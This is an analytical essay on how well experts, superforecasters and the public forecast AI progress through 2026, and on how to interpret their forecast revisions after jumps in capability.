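The Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people a broader set of questions in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held between June and October 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT. Some were superforecasters, generalists with excellent records on short-range questions, mostly about politics and economics. The others were experts on particular risks, including AI and climate change. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, and the institute scored the forecasts on them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

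The table shows the probability each group had assigned to the four results that concerned AI, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
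| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four results were unrelated, the superforecasters' figures imply about a 3 in 100,000 chance of all of them happening. If they always happened together, the chance would be 2.3%, the lowest of the four individual forecasts. All four depended on progress in language models, so 2.3% is probably the fairer measure of the surprise, which is still large.

The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, but the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. The experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters about both AI and climate technology, which made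 them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. Across all the questions, the two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly.

Individual participants also failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that many questions suited these formulas because the questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but still not clearly better than extending the trend, which was also hard to beat for energy costs. Participants' accuracy on these short-range questions had almost no correlation with their views on the long-term risks.

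### Forecasts for the end of 2025

People who already expected rapid progress did much better over a single year. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) covers 421 readers and followers of the website AI Digest, who predicted between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025 where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared their median forecasts with the results.

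| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 = human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
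| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

These forecasts were close on most of the benchmarks and slightly too high on one. They were far too low on revenue and too high on public concern. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted higher scores than the rest, but were not significantly more accurate.

The forecast for FrontierMath was almost perfect partly because of when people answered the survey. In December 2024, while the survey was still open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 24%. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* reports that this already exceeded the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the announcement. Those who answered afterwards gave much higher figures. The survey's overall median therefore combines forecasts from an early group, whose median was exceeded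 within weeks, and a later group that had seen o3's score.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started a longer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its methods and first results. 339 experts took part in the first three surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

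The surveys run about once a month. Each has five or six questions on topics such as investment in AI, what AI systems can do, how widely people use them and how they affect society. For a yes-or-no event, members give a probability. For a quantity such as a benchmark score, they usually give a central forecast and their 25th and 75th percentiles. They also explain their reasoning. Experts earn about $167 per survey, and the most accurate forecasters win prizes.

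Of the experts who took part on the panel, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct resources to where they do the most good, compared with 14% of those invited. Employees of the top AI laboratories were 18% of those invited but only 8% of those who answered. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for these differences, and the results barely changed.

Not every question has a factual answer. One asks members which of three scenarios, from slow to rapid progress, the panel will choose in 2030 as the best description of AI at that time. The institute revised its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, after readers objected to how it had presented the answers.

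The table draws mainly on Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, which compares many of the forecasts with later events. Benjamin Todd writes about AI and joined the panel in August 2025.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 75% by 2030 (median expert) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard programming problems | 14% in 2026 (median expert) | 33% around the end of 2025 |
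| Length of software task AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work assisted by AI | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90bn by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100bn by July 2026 |

The clearest miss is on FrontierMath. The score was 19% when the panel made its forecasts, and only 23% of the experts expected AI to solve at least 90% of the problems by 2030. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* notes that an update in June 2026 dealt with errors in 42% of the problems, so scores from before and after it are not strictly comparable. But the update cannot explain the early part of the miss, because the score passed 32% in 2025. Todd had forecast that level for the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel's forecasts.

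The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert did not expect AI to score 33% on a programming test until the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed in December 2025. A reader pointed out that the test had just 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. On a test that short, a model that can solve a third of such problems would usually score between 20% and 47%. Todd gives an even higher score of 53% for the end of 2025, so the forecast was clearly too low, but a single score on this test is weak evidence of how much too low.

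The most optimistic public predictions came closer. Todd finds that leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic, and that what they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months. Progress has also been 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, a scenario of unusually rapid development. This doesn't prove that these people had better judgement, because anyone who always predicts rapid progress will look good when progress is rapid, just as the model that predicted the Delta wave looked good in July 2021.

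### A Millennium Prize problem

The largest surprise was in mathematics. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the results of a December 2024 AI Impacts survey of people who had published at leading AI venues. Respondents estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems chosen by the Clay Mathematics Institute in 2000. Todd reports that the median estimate was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow. Todd writes that AI "seems to have" solved it, and that formal validation could take several years. By October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

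If the solution holds, the median forecast was 28 years too late, but the median does not show how unlikely researchers thought an early solution was. Someone who assumes the same chance every year, and a 50% chance within 30 years, would put the yearly chance at 2.3% and the chance of a solution in the first two years at about 4.5%, which is low but not negligible.

In August and September 2025, LEAP's experts gave a 10% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Wave 2*, 2025). Opinions varied widely, and a quarter put the chance by 2030 at 50% or more. When a single event that was given a 10% chance happens, it is weak evidence of bad forecasting. But the same panel also underestimated progress on FrontierMath and in programming, so bad luck on one question is not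 a full explanation.

### Did the old trend hold forecasts back?

Todd gives a simple reason for the low forecasts. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster pace would last or fall back to the earlier one. Todd's forecasts were often halfway between the two:

forecast = 0.5 × old trend + 0.5 × faster trend

Here the weight on the prior is one half. The midpoint is the right average for a forecaster who thinks the two trends equally likely, so this weight was too high only if the evidence already favoured the faster, recent trend. Even with the right weight, a forecaster's predictions will all be too low if the faster trend continues, because they depend on which trend continues. Todd also allowed too little for further acceleration, so giving the recent trend full weight would not have removed the whole error.

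Todd also blames a second mistake, misreading the scale of benchmark scores. When progress is steady, a low score tends to grow by a similar factor over equal periods, so a rise from 2% to 4% is comparable to one from 10% to 20%, not to one from 10% to 12%. A common way to account for this, while keeping scores below 100%, is to track the ratio of solved to unsolved problems.

FrontierMath allows a rough test of these two explanations. The best score on it rose from 2% in late November 2024 to 19% in mid-2025, roughly eight months later. The table extrapolates from that change in two ways.

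| | After 8 more months | After 16 more months |
|---|---|---|
| Same gain in percentage points | 36% | 53% |
| Same growth in the ratio of solved to unsolved | 73% | 97% |

The second method comes close to the actual score of 94% in September 2026. Choosing the wrong scale could therefore put a forecast off by more than 40 points. But Todd's forecast of 32% for the end of 2026 was well below even the straight-line figure, and most of the panel's forecasts were lower still. They must have expected the gains to slow, as people would if they gave a lot of weight to the older trend. Two readings are weak evidence for any trend, though, and much of that rise came at once, with o3. A cautious forecaster could reasonably have treated it as a one-time jump and expected the old pace to resume.

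### Outdated figures

Some forecasts were too low because forecasters had been given an outdated figure. LEAP told its members that generative AI assisted 2% of work hours in the United States. Murphy and colleagues later explained that this number came from an early version of a study, and that the revised version implied about 4.1%. Most forecasters predicted 4% for the end of 2025, double the figure they had seen, and the result was 5.7%. If they had doubled the revised figure instead, they would have predicted 8.2%, which would have been too high, so the outdated figure is enough to explain the whole miss on this question.

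An outdated baseline explains less than half of the error in the revenue forecasts. AI Digest's survey gave a baseline of $4.7 billion, which used a figure for OpenAI from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the total was about $6.4 billion by the end of that year. The median forecast was $16 billion, or 3.4 times the survey's baseline. The same multiple of $6.4 billion would have been about $22 billion, closing about 40% of the gap to the actual $30.4 billion. The rest of the error came from underestimating growth. Many respondents assumed that revenue would keep growing two- to threefold a year, but it grew 4.8-fold.

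In Steinhardt's contests, the forecasting platform may have made a similar problem worse. A participant suspected that Hypermind's display of current scores had led uninformed forecasters to predict lower scores, and wondered whether some of its 2023 forecasts were old ones that nobody had updated. In the final figures, an outdated forecast looks the same as one from a forecaster who stuck to a prior, but fresh data would be enough to correct it, without any change in the forecaster's view of AI.

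### Wrong ideas about what is hard

Forecasters also misjudged which tasks would be difficult for AI. Todd had expected a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new mathematical ideas, and gave AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027. Some of AI Digest's respondents thought hacking contests would be hard for AI without looking at how quickly scores were already rising. Many also doubted that AI could give non-experts meaningful help in making biological or chemical weapons. The median respondent gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of that risk from medium to high in 2025, which it did.

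The belief that mathematical research requires something AI lacks is also a prior, but it differs from trusting an old trend too much. Faster progress on ordinary benchmarks would do little to change it, because someone who holds it doesn't expect benchmark scores to predict research ability. They would need to see AI do original mathematics before changing their mind.

Forecasters may also have relied on the wrong part of the historical record, although, as with solar power, another part was a good guide. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) say in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that scores get so close to the maximum that the test is no longer informative. Someone who started from that history would have expected rapid gains on almost any new benchmark.

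### Which questions researchers ask

The choice of questions makes forecasters look more pessimistic than they are. Questions about benchmarks are easy to write and score, and AI tends to be good at tasks with those qualities. Planned Obsolescence (2026), a blog about the future of AI, acknowledges this bias in its own forecasts. It published ten predictions for the year in January 2026. By August, AI was far ahead of the predictions in mathematics and roughly on track in planning events and making videos. No AI had come close to organising a typical wedding for 100 guests from start to finish.

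An earlier tournament on Metaculus shows a similar divide. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, found that the tournament's forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in measures of academic publishing. They also overestimated some economic indicators, though by less.

Scoring forecasts early adds to the bias. We know a forecast for the end of 2026 was too low as soon as the best score on the benchmark passes it, but we can't know it was too high until the date arrives. Most of the forecasts Todd checked in October 2026 were for the end of that year or later, so most of the misses visible by then were bound to be underestimates. This doesn't affect the 2022 tournament, where the institute waited for each question to resolve and still found that both groups had underestimated AI progress.

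Forecasts were more accurate where the old trend continued. Todd agreed with most forecasters that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment, and by October 2026 it had not. Relying heavily on the past worked there, and relying on it more would have improved the forecasts for hydrogen and carbon capture. The same approach failed on AI benchmarks because the pace of progress had changed.

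The evidence that priors caused those failures is still mostly one forecaster's memory of his own reasoning. Todd says that by the end of 2025 he had corrected both the halfway forecasts and the misread scale, and that his later forecasts were more accurate. If other panel members had also given too much weight to the old trend, their forecasts should have risen as the faster trend continued, even on questions with up-to-date starting figures.

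## How far experts revised their AI forecasts, and whether they diverged

By early 2026, AI's benchmark scores had exceeded most forecasts, so forecasters had good reason to reconsider their longer-run expectations. A matched panel is the best test of whether they did and whether their views diverged, and LEAP provides one spanning nine months.

### The same people, nine months later

In the summer of 2025, and again between 20 April and 11 May 2026, LEAP asked its members how large an impact AI would have on society by 2040. They answered on the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, a "technology of the decade". Electricity is at level 8 (the century), agriculture at level 9 (the millennium) and the rise of humans at level 10 (the epoch). Members gave a probability for each level.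 The table shows the average level expected by the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters halved, from 0.36 levels to 0.17. But the public hardly revised its forecasts, so its gap with the superforecasters doubled, from 0.32 to 0.64. Most people follow AI news less closely than the panel does, and the public may have lagged for the same reason that inattentive economists do.

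These averages don't show how much weight forecasters put on their priors. They fit the updating rule if both groups gave their priors a weight of 0.47 and took the year's news to imply a level of 8.24. They fit equally well if both groups took the news to imply a level of 9, and the experts gave their priors a weight of 0.82 and the superforecasters 0.74. Forecasters may have revised little because the news seemed modest or because they held firmly to their earlier views.

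Individual forecasts changed more than the averages suggest. While 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first forecast, 15% raised it by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one. Large downward revisions are surprising after a year of rapid progress. Some of the participants who lowered their forecasts may have decided that society would adopt AI slowly, and others may have interpreted a vague question differently the second time.

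People who revise their forecasts in opposite directions can end up closer together. If one person rises from 6 to 8 while another falls from 9.5 to 8.2, the gap between them shrinks from 3.5 levels to 0.2. If they had started at 7.5 and 8, moves of the same size would have pushed them further apart. The institute's summary does not give the spread within each group, and the narrower gap between the groups' averages is a poor substitute for it. If the groups were equally large and forecasts within each had a standard deviation of one level, halving that gap would reduce the variance of the combined panel by only about 2%.

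Some indirect evidence suggests that the experts moved closer together. The share who thought "technology of the century" the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%. Among superforecasters, the most popular answer was "technology of the decade" in 2025, with 38%, and "technology of the century" in 2026, with 43%. The remaining answers in each group could still have become more spread out, but these figures show no sign that the panel split.

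Comparing surveys of different people can misrepresent how far experts revised their forecasts. AI Impacts surveyed published AI researchers in 2022 and again in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. The combined forecast for when machines would have an even chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people moved from 2060 to 2047, but most of the 2023 respondents had not taken the 2022 survey. The question's wording also changed the forecast more than the survey year did. When AI Impacts asked in 2023 when machines could take over every occupation, instead of every task, the date was 2116.

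People may also revise a forecast because they learn something about the present. For example, an expert who has not tried the latest models might raise her estimate of a risk when she learns what they can already do. Her earlier forecast would have been based partly on out-of-date knowledge, which is easier to correct than a mistaken theory of how AI will develop.

### Near forecasts and distant ones

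The 2026 survey also asked about the 80% time horizon measured by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. This is the length of software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that an AI system completes 80% of the time. It was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters.

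On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. In proportional terms, almost nine tenths of the growth experts had forecast for the next eight months had already happened. The baseline partly explains this, because Anthropic had already announced the model in April.

The median expert gave even odds that an AI system would reach a horizon of eight hours by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. The table combines these dates with the forecasts for the end of 2026 to estimate how quickly each group expected the horizon to double, assuming that the eight-hour mark falls in the middle of the forecast year.

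| Group | Doubling time to the end of 2026 | Doubling time from then to 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7 months | 2.8 years |
| Superforecasters | 7 months | 1.3 years |
| Public | 8 months | 7.4 years |

All three groups expected rapid growth for the rest of 2026 and then a sharp slowdown. They may have had good reasons, such as believing that longer tasks require abilities that today's systems lack. The medians for the two questions may also come from different people, which makes the implied doubling times approximate. Still, the groups nearly agreed about the next eight months, where they could all extrapolate the same recent data, but differed by up to nine years on the more distant milestone. Patton and Timmermann found a similar pattern among economists.

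The panel expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) even later. The survey's definition required a system that could outperform 90% of professionals on almost all the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. Assuming that happened, the median date was 2050. Including the 20% chance that it would not happen by 2100 moves the date for even odds to the late 2050s.

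The panel followed the faster trend in its short-term forecasts but still expected slower progress in the long run. That could be sensible judgement or too much attachment to a prior. It doesn't show that members relied more on their priors *because* of the jump in AI, since nobody has estimated how much weight they gave those priors before and after it.

### Disagreement about AI's effects

Panel members already disagreed widely in 2025. Murphy and colleagues attributed 51% of the total variation in experts' forecasts to disagreement between people and 49% to each person's own uncertainty. A quarter of the experts put the chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 above 81%, and another quarter put it below 30%. A quarter expected drugs discovered with AI to bring in most of the revenue from newly approved US drugs in 2040, while another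 quarter expected them to bring in less than 10%.

OpenAI's AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem largely settled the mathematics question. It did much less to settle the question about drug revenue, because that also depends on clinical trials, regulators and how quickly companies adopt new methods.

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. Respondents first gave an overall forecast for the US economy, then separate forecasts assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. They also gave the probability of each scenario. This let the researchers separate disagreement about how fast AI will advance from disagreement about how a given advance would affect the economy.

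The median respondent in every group expected GDP to grow by 2.5% a year, somewhat above standard projections. Experts expected growth of around 4% if AI progress was rapid. The economists' ordinary forecasts were fairly close together, but their forecasts for rapid progress covered a much wider range. Karger and colleagues found that most of the experts' disagreement about the long-run economy came from their views on AI's economic effects, and less of it from their views on how fast AI would progress. Forecasts also varied more within groups than between them.

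Disagreement during a jump in capability can be hard to interpret. Suppose two economists both expect 2% growth without rapid AI progress, but with it, one expects 3% and the other 8%.

| Chance both give to rapid progress | First economist's forecast | Second economist's forecast | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.2% | 3.2% | 1 point |
| 60% | 2.6% | 5.6% | 3 points |

The two forecasters always agree on how likely rapid AI progress is, even as they revise that estimate. Yet their economic forecasts end up three times as far apart as before, because they disagree about how rapid progress would affect the economy. That disagreement had little effect on their forecasts while both thought rapid progress unlikely. Neither has put more weight on a prior or read the news differently.

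LEAP's next two surveys asked about the risks and benefits of AI under different rates of progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050 at 1% if progress was slow and 5% if it was rapid. The institute defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports a median forecast of 5% growth in advanced economies in 2050 under rapid progress, with a one-in-ten chance of at least 10%. Individual experts are very unsure of AI's effects even when they assume a given rate of progress.

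### The METR assessment of November 2026

LEAP's matched comparison ended in May 2026, before AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem and before a METR report led some forecasters to revise much further. For that report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data on models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

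The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

A doubling in the pace of overall AI progress implies a much larger speed-up in researchers' work, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. AI improves through more computing power and better algorithms, so if only the algorithms speed up, they must improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra suggests two to three times as fast. Better algorithms in turn require both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, researchers' work must speed up by the square of that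 figure, or four to nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to roughly ten times to allow for easy discoveries running out. The estimate is very uncertain, but Anthropic's staff informally reported a similar figure of about twelve.

In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) of the AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario, said in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecast dates had moved only slightly earlier. They predicted when an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Daniel Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Eli Lifland's was January 2030. They differed even more about how late it might happen. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance that it would happen by April 2030, while Lifland gave a 90% chance that it would happen by October 2070.

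Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published a very different forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all expected AI to reach a more demanding milestone in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. At that milestone, a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given this a 50% chance before 2029. The group named METR's report as the biggest single reason for the change.

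Lifland and colleagues took METR's estimates to mean that AI was speeding up progress about 1.7-fold. Even their most aggressive model, built on Kokotajlo's assumptions, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026. That is below the 5% threshold at which the forecaster in the earlier example of Ortoleva's theory reconsidered her model. They responded similarly, looking for what had gone wrong with the model and extrapolating several trends outside it. They found no firm answer about what had gone wrong, and the extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

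They also still used the old model, running it many times and keeping only the simulated histories in which AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold by November. This method applies Bayes' rule by simulation, and it gave a median of February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May, the dates moved later, because growth between May and November then had to be slower than in most of the other histories. The revision therefore combined ordinary updating with some loss of confidence in the model.

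The public part of METR's assessment may be too weak to justify so large a revision. Someone who really believed the 4% figure would need evidence 24 times as likely with the speed-up as without it just to reach even odds. Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations. Matching the simulations to 1.7 leaves out most of this uncertainty.

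On the other hand, forecasters don't have to trust a model's 4% completely, and they had evidence besides METR's report. Anthropic had published data on how much of its research AI was leading. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that a company document six weeks earlier had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5-fold. According to the same article, METR's own team had not expected much acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. Mowshowitz made only minor revisions because he had already made the major ones. A forecaster who clings to an old trend would also revise little, so the size of a revision alone can't distinguish someone who updated early from someone who failed to update.

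### Different conclusions from the same news

Other well-informed people still disagreed after the report. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) describes a change of mind over three months. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By 13 November, Patel expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. Patel cites METR's findings but puts more emphasis on mathematics, where in about two years AI had gone from struggling with school contests to solving a Millennium Prize problem. Patel argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics AI is good at, because researchers can test whether an idea works.

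Two weeks later, Patel hosted a discussion between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040, while Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027. Erdil put the probability that AI would set off an "intelligence explosion" and surpass every human expert before 2029 at about 20%, and Kokotajlo put it above 50%.

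The two men seem further apart in their dates than in their probabilities, and both agreed that the difference in probability was not huge. Erdil's 20% is equivalent to odds of 1 to 4, so one piece of evidence four times as likely in a world heading for an explosion as in one that isn't would raise it to 50%. Comparing median dates can exaggerate both disagreements and revisions, because a median can move by many years when a forecaster's probability for an early date crosses 50%, even if that probability has changed only modestly.

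Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree mainly about whether better AI can keep improving AI research with a fixed amount of computing power. Kokotajlo thinks it probably can, and that progress would then accelerate greatly. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to make this likely within three years. METR's estimate does little to settle the matter because it measures how much research has sped up so far, so people can fully accept it and still disagree about whether the acceleration will reinforce itself or fade. More than a year earlier, METR (2025) had described a similar split between experts who expected automated AI research to transform the economy and others who were sceptical.

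Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, was between the two on the near future. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano saw a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down. These people are not a matched panel, and those who change their minds dramatically are more likely to write about it. Their forecasts show that they disagreed widely in November 2026, but not that their disagreement had grown. Within the AI Futures Project, where earlier forecasts are available, the shock seems to have brought people's views closer together, at least on whether AI would take over AI research in 2027. Their estimates of the chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 still ranged from 35% to 65%.

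### How the three views fare

Of the forecasts, the long-range ones best fit the view that forecasters fall back on priors in turbulent times. LEAP's members made small changes to their expectations for 2040 and predicted a slowdown soon after 2026. But the view also implies that forecasters put more weight on priors during a jump than before it. The record doesn't test that, because long-range forecasts depend heavily on priors even in normal times. The experts and superforecasters also didn't move apart on average, whereas two groups with different priors would tend to diverge if both started to rely on them more.

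Forecasters gave new data a lot of weight in their short-range forecasts. The panel expected METR's time horizon to more than double in eight months, which few people would predict if they relied mainly on a slow historical average. Their forecasts could still be too low, because the starting figure was old and AI progress kept accelerating.

The AI Futures revision is the clearest case of a shock making forecasters rely less on their priors. Unlike economists' response to the pandemic, it changed their long-range beliefs. Increased attention to AI cannot explain the revision, since these forecasters follow AI for a living. But they are a handful of co-authors who already expected rapid progress, and a few hundred economists and computer scientists may respond differently.

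The theory that people misjudge how often the world changes is harder to test, because its prediction depends on how one describes the setting. AI had changed pace before, and several separate benchmarks had improved quickly, so the theory would predict that LEAP's members reacted too little. But METR's report was a single estimate from one company, with much of the evidence hidden, and a forecaster could easily overreact to it. The 2040 outcome is far off, but the AI Futures authors have made a forecast that others can check much sooner. If Anthropic and its rivals still depend on human researchers at the end of 2027, without having deliberately slowed down, that will be evidence that the authors overreacted in November 2026.

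## How to read expert views during a jump in AI capability

Suppose a panel's median date for some milestone moves from 2045 to 2040 after a jump in AI capability. The revision alone doesn't show whether the experts considered the jump weak evidence for an earlier date or held firmly to their old view.

### What a five-year revision reveals

If the evidence alone suggests 2030, the updating rule gives the weight the panel put on it:

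weight on the evidence = (old date − new date) ÷ (old date − date the evidence suggests)

This is (2045 − 2040) ÷ (2045 − 2030), or one third, so the weight on the prior was two thirds. But a reader of the survey doesn't know what date the members took the evidence to suggest. The same revision fits many combinations:

| Date the evidence alone suggests | Weight on the evidence | Weight on the prior | New forecast |
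|---|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 2040 |
| 2035 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2040 |
| 2030 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 2040 |

To tell these apart, researchers could ask each member what date she would give based on the new evidence alone. They should also ask how far off that date might be, because a high weight on the prior can be correct. Suppose a member answers 2030, and her prior had a standard deviation of 10 years. If she thinks the evidence has a typical error of 14 years, the right weight on the evidence is one third. If she thinks the typical error is 5 years, the right weight is 0.8, so she should have moved to 2033 and has under-reacted by her own standards.

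People may find it hard to set aside an earlier view, or may choose an answer that justifies the forecast they have just given. Asking them how they would respond to evidence before it arrives reduces this problem. In a 2025 pilot, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters what they would predict about AI's acceleration and its effects on society, given several hypothetical results. If one of those results later occurs, a reader can compare how each person actually revises their forecast with how they said they would. The comparison is rough, since other news will also have arrived by then.

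On yes-or-no questions, converting probabilities to odds helps show how strongly a forecaster reacts to evidence, because a strong reaction can look small in percentage points. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the example of a sceptic who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% and would raise it to 3.37% if a certain event happened. A more worried forecaster starts at 25% and would drop to 6.2% after a different event. The sceptic would move by only about 2 percentage points and the worried forecaster by 19, but the sceptic's odds would rise 3.5-fold and the other's would fall fivefold, so both would be reacting strongly.

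### What to check in a survey

Readers should date expert views by when people gave them, which can be long before publication. AI Impacts surveyed 1,580 researchers in December 2024 and published the results in 2026. Anyone who took these as current opinions would think that researchers had ignored more than a year of rapid progress. Even a forecast a few months old can predate a jump. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. After OpenAI published its solution in September, readers could still use that forecast to judge how surprising the result was, but not to learn what the forecasters now believed.

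Experts who answer after a jump may not know about it, because AI companies keep their strongest models and much of their data private. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on a private version of a report that Anthropic had published in August. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. An outsider who made a cautious forecast in August could have read all the public evidence carefully and still missed the acceleration.

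Company insiders have information that outsiders lack, but their forecasts are hard to interpret too. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of the staff and 26% of the other adults said it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less. Some of the gap in expectations may therefore come from experience with AI. But people who expect a lot from AI are also more likely to join an AI company, so the gap doesn't measure how much the company's private data would change an outsider's mind.

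A change between two surveys may also reflect a change in who answered. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that the AI Impacts forecast moved from 2060 to 2047 between 2022 and 2023, while the number of respondents grew from 738 to 2,778. AI Impacts also drew the 2023 sample from six publication venues instead of two. Suppose 30% of the 2023 respondents still expected 2060, like the earlier group, and the other 70% had always expected 2041. The average would fall to about 2047 without anyone changing their mind. This is an extreme case. Readers could test for it by comparing only respondents from the two original venues.

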